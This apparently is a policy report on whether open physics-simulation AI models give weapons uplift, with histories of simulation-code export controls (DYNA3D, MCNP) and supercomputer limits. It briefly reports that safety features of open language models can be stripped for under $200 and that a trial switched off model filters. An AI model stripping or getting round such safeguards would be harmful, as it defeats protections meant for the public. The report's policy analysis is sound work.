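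In a Cold War exercise described in Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb*, Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to see what they could design from unclassified sources alone, and they produced a design on paper. The exercise is often cited against the tacit-knowledge argument, and it suggests that capable scientists can make some progress with explicit knowledge. But the three physicists never had to obtain material or build anything, which is where most of the unexpected work arose in MacKenzie and Spinardi's account.

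Dennis also points out that tacit knowledge can be built into equipment. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, a laboratory typically relied on one gifted technician who could make it work. Manufacturers later automated the method, and now a user needs only to learn to operate the machine. Similarly, a laboratory that wanted a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, in the 1930s usually had to hire somebody who had trained with its inventor at Berkeley, but companies now sell accelerators to factories.

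The best reason to think an emulator could reduce the need for skill is probably that a less experienced person could use it without acquiring an expert modeller's judgement, if developers could build that judgement into a reliable product. Commercial simulation packages have already done some of this.

Current models are a long way from being such a product. A DNA-copying machine works reliably within known limits, but the errors of physics foundation models are hard to predict, so users have to know what a plausible answer looks like. An expert may still find a fast but unreliable tool useful because they can discard the bad answers, which a beginner cannot do. For now, these models probably save more time for people who already know how to simulate a system than for people who don't.

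### Copying, fine-tuning and target data

Open weights spread easily. The most detailed official discussion of this is *Public Safety*, a chapter in a 2024 report on open-weight AI models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department. The chapter is about large language models and biological design tools. It notes that a developer cannot realistically reverse a release, that altered versions can circulate without the developer's knowledge, and that modifying a released model takes far fewer resources and less technical knowledge than training a new one.

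Some of NTIA's concerns apply only weakly to physics models. One is that people can strip the safety features from an open language model, which in one case cost less than $200. The physics models described earlier have no such features, because they take in and return numbers and do not converse or refuse requests.

NTIA also distinguishes between language models, which mainly pass on information already available, and biological design tools, which may generate new information. A physics emulator is closer to a design tool, since it predicts the behavior of a system that may never have been simulated. Concern about such a model therefore can't be dismissed just because its training data were public.

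The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that less than a month after the release of Evo, a model trained on DNA sequences, outsiders had fine-tuned it on proteins from a type of virus that infects humans. The center concluded that when weights are public, a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability is "far from final". The same must be true of a physics model, since somebody else could later train it on the sensitive simulations its developer left out.

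However, that person needs the data, which for a physics model come either from experiments or from a conventional code that already handles the system. Anyone who can produce enough good examples with a code can already simulate the system, so fine-tuning mostly makes further predictions faster. The Fraunhofer method described earlier needs fewer solved examples, but its user has to know the correct equation. For experimental data, the obstacle is access to high-quality and relevant tests, as the Energy Department identified in 1998.

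The results then need to be checked against measurements. Conventional codes have the same problem, which is why American laboratories devoted so many nuclear tests to checking theirs. An emulator adds its own errors to those of the code that trained it, so it does not reduce the need for measurements and may increase it. This argument is strongest for nuclear weapons, because few countries have test data and almost all have stopped testing. It is weaker for conventional engineering, where aircraft companies, for example, can measure their own products, and much of the relevant physics is the same in civil and military work.

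A weapons programme also needs materials and engineering. Dennis lists computing power among the requirements of a nuclear programme, along with enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, and institutions able to run a very large project. NTIA likewise says that design information may not be the highest barrier to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because somebody still has to make the material. A physics foundation model supplies none of these things. Better simulation can reduce the number of prototypes an engineering project needs, but this only helps an organisation that can build prototypes.

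### What a measurement of uplift looks like

No published study appears to measure uplift from a physics emulator. The arguments above rest on history, on what the models need to run, and on benchmarks that compare one network with another. The evidence is better in biology, where researchers have run a controlled trial with human participants.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet only. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the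 people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers had registered their main measure of success in advance.

Four people in the language-model group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The language-model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group.

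Too few people finished for the trial to reveal much about the main question. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with language models, and outside forecasters had also expected far more people to succeed. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a small reduction and a substantial increase. The language-model group also got further through the procedures, and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

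Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may fail to notice when a model's answer is wrong, so benchmarks written by experts may overestimate how much a model helps a beginner. They warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate, since models and people's skill at using them are both improving. The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory.

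The trial cannot replace a measurement in physics. A language model answers questions, explains procedures and interprets photographs, while a physics foundation model predicts the next frame of a simulation. The physics model's likely users already run simulations, so a result for novices would cover the wrong group. An emulator would also have to be compared with a conventional simulation code rather than a search engine. The biologists could check directly whether a participant had grown healthy cells, but an emulator's prediction has to be checked against a later experiment, and the check is only as good as that experiment.

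The standard of evidence does carry over. Hong and colleagues compared what people achieved with the tool to what similar people achieved without it, and they stated how uncertain the difference was. Benchmark scores for physics models don't measure that difference. Users who have good codes might gain little from a model with excellent scores, and some might still save time with one whose scores are mediocre. The lack of such a study for physics models is also not evidence that uplift is zero.

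### Novices, small groups and states

Current physics foundation models probably give novices almost no uplift. A person who doesn't know how to set up a simulation cannot prepare the opening frames, choose data for fine-tuning or recognise a bad result, and the models offer no explanations that might help them learn. A language model is more likely to help a novice. The effect in Hong's trial was modest, but today's language models are considerably stronger than those of mid-2025.

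A small group might include a trained engineer who could use these models properly. But that engineer could also use public or commercial codes, and the group would still lack materials, facilities and a way of testing. The 1995 finding that controls on computers would not fundamentally affect terrorist groups' access to nuclear weapons suggests that easier simulation would not either. There is less public evidence about other kinds of weapon, as GAO found when it asked officials, so judgements about them have to be more tentative.

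States starting a nuclear programme are in a similar position on simulation. The Energy Department says they would probably begin with simple weapons that need little computing, and Dennis says they would spend most of their effort building an industry and gaining experience. They would also have no test data of their own for fine-tuning. In conventional arms, by contrast, a state with a competent industry can test what it makes and may employ many engineers who run simulations every day, so an emulator could plausibly shorten its design work, as it might for a civil manufacturer. This would save time and money, but how much is currently unknown.

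An emulator would be most useful to established weapons states, because they have the codes, specialists and test records. If emulators become accurate enough, these states could use them to explore more designs or get more out of limited computing. This fits the Energy Department's view in 1998 that powerful computers would help China's weapons programme more than the programmes of countries just beginning.

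But these states also depend least on weights released by others, because they can train their own models on data that no outsider has. Scientists from all three American weapons laboratories already publish research on physics foundation models, including the generalisation tests by Chu and colleagues and the position paper by Choi and colleagues. This is not evidence of weapons use, because the laboratories also do a great deal of civil science. It does mean that the countries with the most to gain from the technique would lose little if nobody released another open model.

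## Which rules have covered simulation software, and how were the codes handled?

American export rules do not restrict most general-purpose simulation programs. A program is much more likely to need a licence if its developers wrote it for a particular military item or checked it against certain kinds of test data. Nuclear software is the main exception, because the Energy Department restricts even programs with many civilian uses.

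### Simulation software listed by subject

The broadest entry on physics simulation is 0D999 on the Commerce Control List. The eCFR lists software for three kinds of calculation or modelling under it: "neutronic" (how neutrons behave, as in a reactor), "radiation transport" (how radiation passes through matter) and "hydrodynamic" (how fluids move). The entry has no threshold for accuracy, size or speed and applies whatever the program's purpose, so read literally it covers a program for predicting river floods.

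It has little practical effect, though, because it requires a licence only for North Korea and Iraq. Sanctions on other countries and the end-use and end-user controls described earlier apply separately.

Entry 0D999 began as part of an easing of US sanctions on North Korea. President Clinton announced the change in September 1999, and the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) put it into effect the following June. Exporters could now send most unlisted items to North Korea without a licence, but the bureau created new entries for items it still wanted to check. These included 0D999 and entries for ring magnets, glove boxes for handling radioactive material, stainless steel plate and precision ball bearings. Officials would generally refuse applications involving military or nuclear users and consider the rest case by case. 0D999 applied only to North Korea at first, and the requirement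 for Iraq came later. The entry therefore kept part of an embargo in place and was never a worldwide control on simulation.

Engineers use wind tunnels to study some of the same things as hydrodynamic programs, but the Commerce list controls tunnels by performance. One entry covers tunnels designed for speeds of Mach 1.2 or more and exempts educational tunnels whose test section is less than 250 mm across. Exporters need a licence to send the controlled tunnels to a wide range of countries. Speed and size are fixed properties of a tunnel, so they are easy to write into a rule. A simulation program's capabilities depend on the computer, the input data and the user, which may be one reason that 0D999 has no similar limits.

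Another entry names design and analysis software for hydraulic fracturing, which extracts oil and gas by cracking rock. BIS can also control software that no entry covers by placing it under 0D521, either because it gives the United States "at least a significant military or intelligence advantage" or for foreign policy reasons. Exporters then need a licence for almost every country, and very few licence exceptions are available.

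### Software for a listed item

Most of the other software entries are tied to particular hardware. Entry 0D606, for example, covers software "specially designed" for developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain military ground vehicles. Similar entries cover software for guns, ammunition, military training equipment and other items. Most software in 0D606 needs a licence for almost every destination.

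The State Department published a legal definition of "specially designed" in April 2013, and the Commerce Department uses a similar one. An item may qualify if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the performance or function that the list describes, or if it is a part or software for use in or with a listed item.

Several exclusions then narrow the definition, including one for software that its developers meant for both listed and unlisted products and one for software they wrote as a general-purpose tool with no particular product in mind. A company that relies on either of these needs documents from the time of development to support its claim. Software that meets any exclusion is not specially designed for the purposes of the Munitions List, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), but another agency's rules may still cover it.

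Suppose a company sells a program that calculates how metal structures bend, and both a maker of delivery vans and a maker of military trucks buy it. The company wrote the program for general use, so the second sale does not make it specially designed. If the military truck maker then pays for a separate program to predict the behaviour of one listed chassis, that program probably is specially designed, even if both programs solve the same equations. The test is workable for a software company, which knows what it set out to build, but it is a poor guide to what a foreign buyer could do with the general version.

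Validation can also matter for jet engine software. Entry 9D004 covers several kinds of this software, including certain programs for detailed modelling of engine flow that are validated with data from wind tunnels or flight tests. An engineer can find the equations of airflow in a textbook, but the measurements come from expensive tests that few organisations can run. A validated program is worth much more to an engine designer than an unvalidated one, so it is reasonable for the rule to focus on validation.

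State Department rules apply a related principle to technical data. The department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2014) explains that when a military item includes components on the Commerce list, data on those components stay under Commerce's rules if a company exports them separately. If the company combines them with data directly related to the military item, the State Department controls the whole collection, so a modest amount of military data can bring a much larger file under the stricter rules.

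Missile controls are broader in that some cover items "usable in" missiles, even if nobody has "configured, modified or specified" the items for that use. Many missile controls come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of governments that coordinate their controls on missiles and drones. The regime explicitly applies the "usable in" test to software as well as equipment, but its item on modelling and simulation is narrower and covers software specially designed to model, simulate or integrate the design of the rockets, drones and major subsystems on the group's list. Two commenters asked the State Department to replace "usable in" with "specially designed" in the Munitions List paragraph on missile parts, because they feared the phrase would catch things nobody meant to control. The department refused because the change would have conflicted with the regime.

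### Simulation on the Munitions List

A few entries on the Munitions List control simulation software itself. The most relevant is in Category XVI, on nuclear weapons. A help page from the business software company Deltek preserves the older wording of paragraph (b), which covered anything "specifically designed or modified" for devising, carrying out or evaluating nuclear tests, including for modelling the use of nuclear weapons. It excepted items "in normal commercial use for other purposes". The preceding paragraph, reproduced in NORC's *US Munitions List Category XVI*, covered items specifically designed or modified for designing, developing or fabricating nuclear weapons.

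In July 2014 the State Department removed most of the category. When a commenter worried that this would leave weapon parts unprotected, the department replied that the Energy Department had always controlled nuclear weapon articles and would continue to do so. The State Department kept a control on tools for simulating the conditions that a nuclear detonation creates, or what those conditions do to equipment, structures or people. It also confirmed that the category covers hardware and software. The eCFR text was the same in July 2026.

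The exception for normal commercial use and the phrase "specifically designed or modified" are gone. The entry covers a narrower subject than it used to, but within that subject the control now depends on what a tool models instead of why its developers wrote it. A company can therefore no longer avoid the control by showing that the tool has ordinary commercial customers. The entry doesn't explain how to classify a general program that models nuclear effects only when a user sets it up to do so. That would probably need a ruling from the department.

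In comments on the same 2014 rule, one commenter argued that the list should drop the simulation software in Category IX, which covers military training equipment, because elsewhere the list controlled software only in connection with hardware. The department disagreed because "the enumerated software is the object of control".

Category XIII includes software for designing vehicles that are hard to detect. It also lists software that predicts infrared signatures "for defense articles" and software that predicts radar cross section, a measure of how strongly an object reflects radar. Because "for defense articles" follows only the infrared part, the radar part, read literally, has no military qualifier.

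The table compares these rules. The last row is an Energy Department regulation that matters mainly for the nuclear codes discussed below.

| Rule | Software covered | What brings a program under it |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce 0D999 | Neutronic, radiation-transport and hydrodynamic modelling | Subject alone, but only for North Korea and Iraq |
| Commerce 0D606 and similar entries | Software for a listed military item | "Specially designed" for the item |
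| Commerce 9D004 (in part) | Detailed modelling of engine flow | Validation with test data |
| Missile regime's modelling item | Modelling and design of listed rockets and drones | "Specially designed" for them |
| Munitions List, Category XIII | Design for low detectability, signature prediction | Subject, in some cases with a military qualifier |
| Munitions List, Category XVI | Nuclear detonation environments and their effects | What the tool models |
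| Energy Department, Part 810 | Certain nuclear codes | Nuclear use, with limits by country and citizenship |

General-purpose programs fall under the first row or under none. This matters for AI because training a model on many kinds of civilian simulation is more like writing a general-purpose program than writing a tool for one weapon. Whether these entries cover trained models at all is a separate legal question.

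### DYNA3D goes public

Many of the codes came from the weapons laboratories of the governments that wrote these rules, and the laboratories had to decide what to do with each one. DYNA3D, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is the best-known code that a laboratory gave away.

In the mid-1970s Livermore was developing a nuclear bomb for aircraft to release at low altitude. It would hit the ground at about 40 metres per second (roughly 145 km/h), and the military needed it not to explode on impact so that the pilot had time to get away. David Benson, who later worked on the DYNA3D code at Livermore, writes in *The History of LS-DYNA* that no three-dimensional software existed for simulating such an impact and that two-dimensional software was inadequate. John Hallquist, a mechanical engineer, wrote the original version of DYNA3D alone. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Big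 Ideas Labs Looks at DYNA3D* puts the 1976 version at 5,000 lines, which is very small by the standards of modern engineering software.

Livermore issued a manual for public distribution in August 1976, and the government cancelled the bomb. The laboratory then received a request from France for the source code, and in 1978 it released DYNA3D into the public domain without restrictions. The Christian Science Monitor's *Making jet engines fail, life jackets float, and cars crash by computer* (1994) explains that the laboratory's weapons simulations were secret but the code was not. Outsiders could therefore have the program without seeing the bomb designs that Livermore had run through it. The export lists make a similar distinction between general programs and military data. However, the public code was not purely civilian. Benson notes that the 1979 version's library of materials included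 explosives.

The 1979 version of DYNA3D ran on the Cray-1 supercomputer, and by the early 1980s the British engine maker Rolls-Royce was using the code. User seminars began in Japan and Europe in 1982. Companies wrote to Livermore for permission to sell their own versions. They didn't need it, because the code was in the public domain, but a laboratory lawyer always sent a letter granting it. By 1988 the laboratory had sent out about 600 tapes of DYNA3D and related programs, and Hallquist had advised around 60 companies and organisations. Energy Department policy encouraged this kind of consulting at the time.

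When a metal structure in a car or bomb crumples, the sheet folds against itself, and a simulation has to detect this contact or the metal will pass through itself. The code's most famous use came from this problem. After Benson joined in 1984, the two developers added a way to handle the contact automatically. Benson, Hallquist and Stillman wrote in a mid-1980s paper that crashworthiness was a priority for Livermore because the laboratory helped the nuclear industry and the military transport radioactive material safely.

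The first DYNA3D simulation of a whole car, in 1986, divided it into 3,439 pieces. By 2005, typical crash models had at least a million. Over the same period, carmakers including General Motors, Chrysler, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen adopted the code or programs derived from it. Netlib's *DYNA3D*, a software listing from the 1990s, says design groups in more than 400 American companies used the code. In 1994, the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Transfer of the DYNA3D structural analysis code* recorded an award to Livermore for technology transfer.

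### What the release gained and cost

The Christian Science Monitor describes how US Electricar, a small manufacturer, used DYNA3D to design a battery tray. Its engineers went through five versions on a computer before running a real crash test. The work took two weeks and cost about $25,000, whereas the traditional method of building and testing each version would have taken six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

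Benson gives larger figures for the Ford Mondeo. Ford crashed 150 prototypes over five years, at an average cost of $250,000 each. Replacing 30% of them with simulation would save roughly ten prototypes a year, or $2.5 million. That is $12.5 million over the five years, so 80 similar projects would save $1 billion. Livermore's claim that the code has saved carmakers billions of dollars is therefore plausible, although Livermore wrote the code and the Mondeo saving is a hypothetical estimate.

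The safety benefits are harder to measure. American road deaths per mile have fallen a great deal over a generation, and the Computer History Museum's *Car Crash Simulation* attributes this largely to seat belts and knowledge from simulations, though the two effects are hard to separate. The museum also notes that safety ratings still require crashing real cars. The US government found public uses for the code too. *Using the Computer and DYNA3D to Save Lives* (Hargrave and Smith, 2001) describes it as a promising tool for analysing cars that run off the road, at a time when crashes killed about 42,000 Americans a year.

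Livermore's own programmes also gained from the release, which was part of the reason for it. Jerry Goudreau, who led the group responsible for the code, recruited industrial partners to test it, and the military got a better program as a result. Goudreau also thought the code would have taken another 10 to 20 years to develop without the military's early investment.

The main drawback was that Livermore lost control of the code. Anyone who had a copy could pass it on, so Livermore could not tell from its list of 600 tapes who had the code. A foreign military engineer could legally have used it for the same kind of analysis that Hallquist had in mind. The published histories don't mention any weapons programme that benefited, but they come mostly from people who worked on the code or admired it, and a laboratory that doesn't track its users would be unlikely to find out. The lack of known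 harm is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

The laboratory also lost its leading developer in 1989, when Hallquist left to found Livermore Software Technology Corporation (LSTC). LSTC's commercial version of the code, LS-DYNA, took over much of the market. According to Benson, the Energy Department had stopped encouraging its employees to consult for industry, and Livermore stopped putting new versions into the public domain after Hallquist left. Benson consulted for LSTC for many years and may not be neutral, but by his account the end of open release had more to do with staff and commerce than with fear of foreign weapons programmes.

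The laboratory still released some code. *Explicit 3-D Hydrodynamic FEM Program* (Lin 2000), an Energy Department software record, describes DYNA3D2000, a later version that became available with its source code in January 2001. The record's distribution code is "COPY/UNL", which probably means the program was copyrighted but open to unlimited distribution. Livermore restricts ParaDyn, a version of DYNA3D for large parallel computers, to its own employees and collaborators in the Defense Department. Engineers outside that group can buy LS-DYNA instead. The restriction protects Livermore's later work, but the basic method has been public since the 1970s.

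### MCNP and the approved user

Los Alamos National Laboratory's MCNP has had a very different history. It simulates radiation by following many individual particles, such as neutrons, along random paths through matter. Hospitals, reactor designers and fusion researchers use such calculations. Scientists also use MCNP as a reference for checking libraries of nuclear data.

The code reaches outsiders through a single distributor at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)* (2024), a paper from the centre, reports that it has sent out more than 23,000 copies since 2010. Over 27% went to foreign organisations, all in approved countries. The code is restricted but not rare, since the centre ships more than 1,000 copies in an ordinary year, while Livermore sent out 600 tapes during DYNA3D's entire public period up to 1988.

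The Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC) deals with regulations from four departments (Commerce, Energy, State and the Treasury, which administers sanctions), according to Valentine (2023). The most important for MCNP is the Energy Department's Part 810, which implements the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and covers technology and help for foreign nuclear activities. An appendix lists countries to which exporters can generally send nuclear technology that is not especially sensitive. For any other country, or for a citizen of one, the centre needs a specific authorisation.

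Radiation transport is also one of the three subjects in Commerce entry 0D999, which requires a licence for only two countries. Part 810 is much stricter, so two programs that solve similar radiation problems can face very different controls, and nuclear codes are an exception to the general pattern in the export lists. Valentine's explanation is that nuclear simulation tools have both peaceful and military uses and can help proliferation. That argument would also apply to other programs that do the same calculations, so the strictness also seems to reflect the Energy Department's responsibility for nuclear technology and for codes from its own laboratories.

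Applicants must give their full name, employer, all citizenships and a work email address, since the centre does not accept Gmail addresses. They must also describe the planned calculations and their purpose. One acceptable purpose is checking that commercial reactor fuel cannot start a chain reaction in storage or transport. The centre restricts or refuses military, naval propulsion and space uses unless the US government directly supports them. Staff check the organisation against government lists of banned parties. RSICC's *Software Export Control Agreement* separately excludes any company or citizen of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan or Syria.

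Each licence covers one approved user. It forbids passing on the code or any variant of it, and it ends when the user leaves the organisation. The user must then dispose of the software and register again with the new employer. If a university puts the code on a shared server, all of the server's administrators need licences. Purdue University's *RSICC License Request* tells users to keep the physical disc safe, keep the approval email on file, and return the disc when they no longer need the software.

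Los Alamos National Laboratory's *How To Get The MCNP Code* says American citizens may request either the source code or the executable, which contains only object code. It advises everyone else to request only the executable, to avoid possible delays in approval. The laboratory's *MCNP Online Class Registration* (2021) asks class applicants for all their citizenships and has a space for officials to record an export approval or denial.

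### What the restrictions gained and cost

The clearest gain is a record of who has the code and what they said they would do with it. Federal investigators, including the FBI, have used the centre's licensing records in several investigations of its customers. The centre can also refuse a doubtful user, an option Livermore gave up when it released DYNA3D. Valentine says that the centre has distributed more than 150,000 packages over 60 years "without issue". That is hard to reconcile with the investigations unless "issue" means a failure by the centre itself. Either way, the claim doesn't show how many unsuitable applicants the system turned away or how many users broke the rules undetected.

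Despite the restrictions, the centre distributes software beyond a small circle of allies. According to its figures for roughly a decade, it sent 44,381 packages to American customers, 1,746 to Canada, 1,211 to France and 146 to China. The totals cover more than 2,000 different packages, including data, so they don't mean that the centre sent MCNP to China. They do show that it screens products and users individually. A general ban would be simpler but would also stop harmless exports.

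The restrictions mainly burden legitimate users. From 2021 to 2023 a standard request cost $950, or $1,188 if it needed federal approval. American nuclear engineering departments and researchers with certain government sponsors paid nothing. Foreign students at American universities can face extra delay because of their citizenship. A researcher with only the executable cannot inspect the method or improve it. DYNA3D had benefited from partners who tested it and told the developers what they needed, and Los Alamos gets fewer chances for such feedback on MCNP.

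MCNP has still become a standard tool despite the restrictions, and demand for it has been growing. Valentine attributes the growth to larger enrolments in nuclear engineering, greater reliance on simulation and new versions of the code. RSICC reported more than 1,200 copies in the first quarter of the 2024 financial year. Science can therefore use a code that not everyone can download.

DYNA3D and MCNP had different markets as well as different release policies, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of restrictions. DYNA3D solved a problem that a huge industry was willing to pay to solve, while MCNP serves a smaller nuclear community that already works under heavy regulation. Unrestricted release of MCNP would not necessarily have created a market like the one for crash simulation, and restrictions on DYNA3D might have delayed that market by many years. These cases also do not show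 how much either decision affected a foreign weapons programme.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Proprietary Software* describes several arrangements between these two that the laboratory now uses. It maintains a separate version of ALE3D, a code that handles several kinds of physics together, for companies and universities in the United States. Research partners can use HYDRA, which simulates laser fusion experiments, only on particular Energy Department computers.

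| Code | Who can use it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| DYNA3D, 1978 release | Anyone | Source code, no restrictions |
| MCNP | Approved individuals in approved countries | Personal licence tied to employer and purpose |
| ALE3D | Defense and Energy Department laboratories and their contractors | Individual agreement |
| ALE3D4I | US companies and academics | Separate version, under licence |
| HYDRA | Partners in fusion research | Access on specified government computers |
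| ParaDyn | Livermore staff and Defense Department collaborators | No public release |

The separate version of ALE3D lets a laboratory serve civilian users without giving them every feature, but the laboratory has to maintain two programs and decide which features belong in each. Access on a government computer is less convenient for the partners and uses some of the laboratory's computing time, but the laboratory can end it later, which it cannot do once a user has a copy. The Oak Ridge centre has started to offer something similar through a secure cloud server, partly for users who would otherwise have trouble getting access. It charges $1,746 per approval, nearly twice the ordinary fee, but this gives some of those users a legal way to run the codes without receiving them.

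## How were powerful computers controlled, and why did the limits keep rising?

Simulation codes needed fast computers, and the United States required export licences for powerful computers throughout the Cold War. From 1991 it set the licensing limit by calculating speed. Between 1993 and 2002 presidents raised that limit almost a thousandfold, usually explaining that ordinary computers had reached it. GAO, the auditor for Congress, repeatedly objected in its reports that nobody had worked out what foreign militaries could do with the computers that no longer needed a licence.

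### CoCom and the first supercomputers

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), founded in 1949. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, explain that its members kept a common list of goods and could veto one another's exports to the Soviet bloc. Supercomputers became an issue in the mid-1970s, when the American firm Cray Research began selling them. Japanese firms could also build them by the early 1980s, and in 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to coordinate sales to third countries, including those outside the Soviet bloc.

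Johnston writes that this arrangement worked until the mid-to-late 1980s, largely because a buyer could hardly acquire and run one of these machines in secret. They were very big, few existed, and they needed long support from the manufacturer. American firms complained, however, that Japan enforced the guidelines less strictly and that Japanese companies sold in markets closed to American ones.

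Other kinds of computer then began to approach supercomputer speeds, and manufacturers wanted a fixed definition of a supercomputer. Congress wrote one into a trade law in 1988. In 1991 the Commerce Department adopted a measure called MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), which remained in use until 2006. Manufacturers calculated the rating from the design of their processors without running a program. It was a theoretical maximum, and a machine's real speed on a given problem could be much lower.

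Under President George H. W. Bush, the United States and Japan revised their arrangement to cover all machines above 195 MTOPS. By 1993 that included workstations, the fast desktop computers that engineers use. Workstation makers lobbied hard, and an executive at Sun Microsystems complained that American firms were losing sales to Taiwanese and Korean rivals outside CoCom. That autumn the Clinton administration raised the definition of a supercomputer to 2,000 MTOPS. Japan protested and raised it only to 1,500. Stephen Bryen, a former Pentagon official, told Congress that looser controls were a "prescription for proliferation" and would repeat the mistakes that had helped Iraq build its weapons programmes.

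CoCom ended in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996 and also keeps common lists, but each member makes its own licensing decisions and none can veto another's sale.

### Four tiers of countries

In his October *Statement on Reform of Computer Export Controls*, Clinton (1995) said that controls must focus on goods with significant security uses that are "not so widely available in open commerce that controls are ineffective". The new rules took effect in January 1996 and sorted countries into four tiers using six criteria, including each country's weapons programmes, its relations with the United States and the risk that goods would be diverted.

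| Tier | Examples | Rule in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | No licence |
| 2 | Most of Latin America and Africa, South-East Asia | Licence above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related users, above 7,000 for anyone |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea | Sales essentially prohibited |

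Under this system, the exporter had to decide whether its customer was civilian or military, which determined whether it needed a licence. GAO pointed out in 1998 that this could be very difficult in China, where sometimes only the US government had the relevant information. The number of computer licences fell from 395 in the 1995 financial year to 42 in 1997.

The administration relied heavily on *Building on the Basics*, the 1995 Stanford study by Goodman and colleagues. It concluded that computers rated at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable and that 7,000 MTOPS machines would be by 1997. The researchers called computers uncontrollable if tracking them would cost more than government and industry were willing to pay. They thought this depended on factors such as a computer's size, how many were sold, whether the maker used resellers, and how easily the owner could upgrade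 it. About two years after a model came out, its first owners would start replacing it, and the manufacturer might no longer know where the old machines had gone.

GAO found no empirical evidence or analysis to support these conclusions. The study never estimated what tracking would cost, and its estimates of how many units would make tracking difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. Officials could not explain how they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS as the limit for military customers when the study had concluded that computers below 4,000 MTOPS could no longer be controlled. The Defense Department had not assessed the threat from such sales because, a former official said, nobody had asked it to.

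GAO showed that the study's conclusion was poorly supported, but not that it was wrong. In July 1999 the White House reported that 2,000 MTOPS computers would be available "in the tens of thousands" within months. By that measure, the study was right about the trend but probably a few years early.

### Whether buyers could get the same machine elsewhere

Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, a product had "foreign availability" if controlled countries could get it from outside the United States without restriction, in enough quantity and of good enough quality to make the American control ineffective. GAO applied this test in 1998 and found that powerful computers did not meet it. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market, Japan and Germany had similar controls, and no American firm reported losing a sale in a tier 3 country to a foreign competitor. China, India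 and Russia built computers in small numbers, mostly thought to run at about 2,000 to 2,500 MTOPS, although China claimed 13,000 for its newest.

The Commerce Department called foreign availability a "Cold War concept" that made little sense in a global market. It preferred to consider whether a machine was available worldwide, regardless of who made it. GAO replied that foreign availability was still the legal test, and that Commerce itself had told Congress a few months earlier that controls should be set above that level. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency added that the United States helped create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts.

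Both sides had a point. A computer that only American firms make can still be very hard to control after resellers have sold thousands of them, and the Chinese and Indian machines used American technology. But GAO's findings weakened the commercial case for relaxing the rules. If Chinese buyers had no other suppliers, a licence requirement mostly meant delay and paperwork for American firms, which could still make the sale if the government approved it.

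### Congress tightens the rules

Reports in 1997 that American computers had reached Russian and Chinese institutes linked to weapons work changed the politics of export controls. According to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997), President Clinton signed new controls into law on 18 November as part of the annual defence authorisation act, despite two earlier veto threats.

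An exporter now had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments then had ten days to object, and if any of them did so in writing, the exporter needed a licence. Officials also had to inspect every such computer after delivery. The president could raise the notification level only after sending Congress a report and waiting six months. The report had to cover whether other countries could supply machines of the new speed, all the militarily significant uses of such machines, and how those uses would affect American security.

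Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, had warned that the notices would "tax sorely" the agencies and could create a bureaucratic logjam. The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* replied with the administration's own figures, which showed that companies were exporting only about two such computers a week, so the notices would not be much work. The notices also had some effect. At a later U.S. House hearing, a speaker cited GAO's finding that the government had asked for a full licence application in more than 10% of cases.

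The objection grew stronger as ordinary computers became faster. Jones noted in the trade press that a Pentium III, a common desktop processor, was rated at 1,300 MTOPS. A workstation with two of them could therefore, in theory, need approval for sale to China.

### The later increases

The administration raised the limits again in July 1999, and there were four more increases by January 2002. The table shows the level above which exports to countries such as China and Russia needed a licence. The first two limits predate the tiers. Most of the other dates are announcement dates, and some changes took effect months later.

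| Date | Limit | What officials had in view |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | Stand-alone supercomputers |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Faster workstations |
| January 1996 | 2,000 (military), 7,000 (civilian) | Stanford forecast for 1997 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 (military), 12,300 (civilian) | 2,000 MTOPS machines in the tens of thousands |
| February 2000 | 20,000 (civilian) | Continued growth in widely sold machines |
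| August 2000 | 28,000 (all users) | Eight-processor machines expected in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | A stopgap while the next administration chose a new approach |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | A new measure, explained below |

The limit of 190,000 was 974 times the limit of 195. From 1996 to 2002, the civilian limit rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months.

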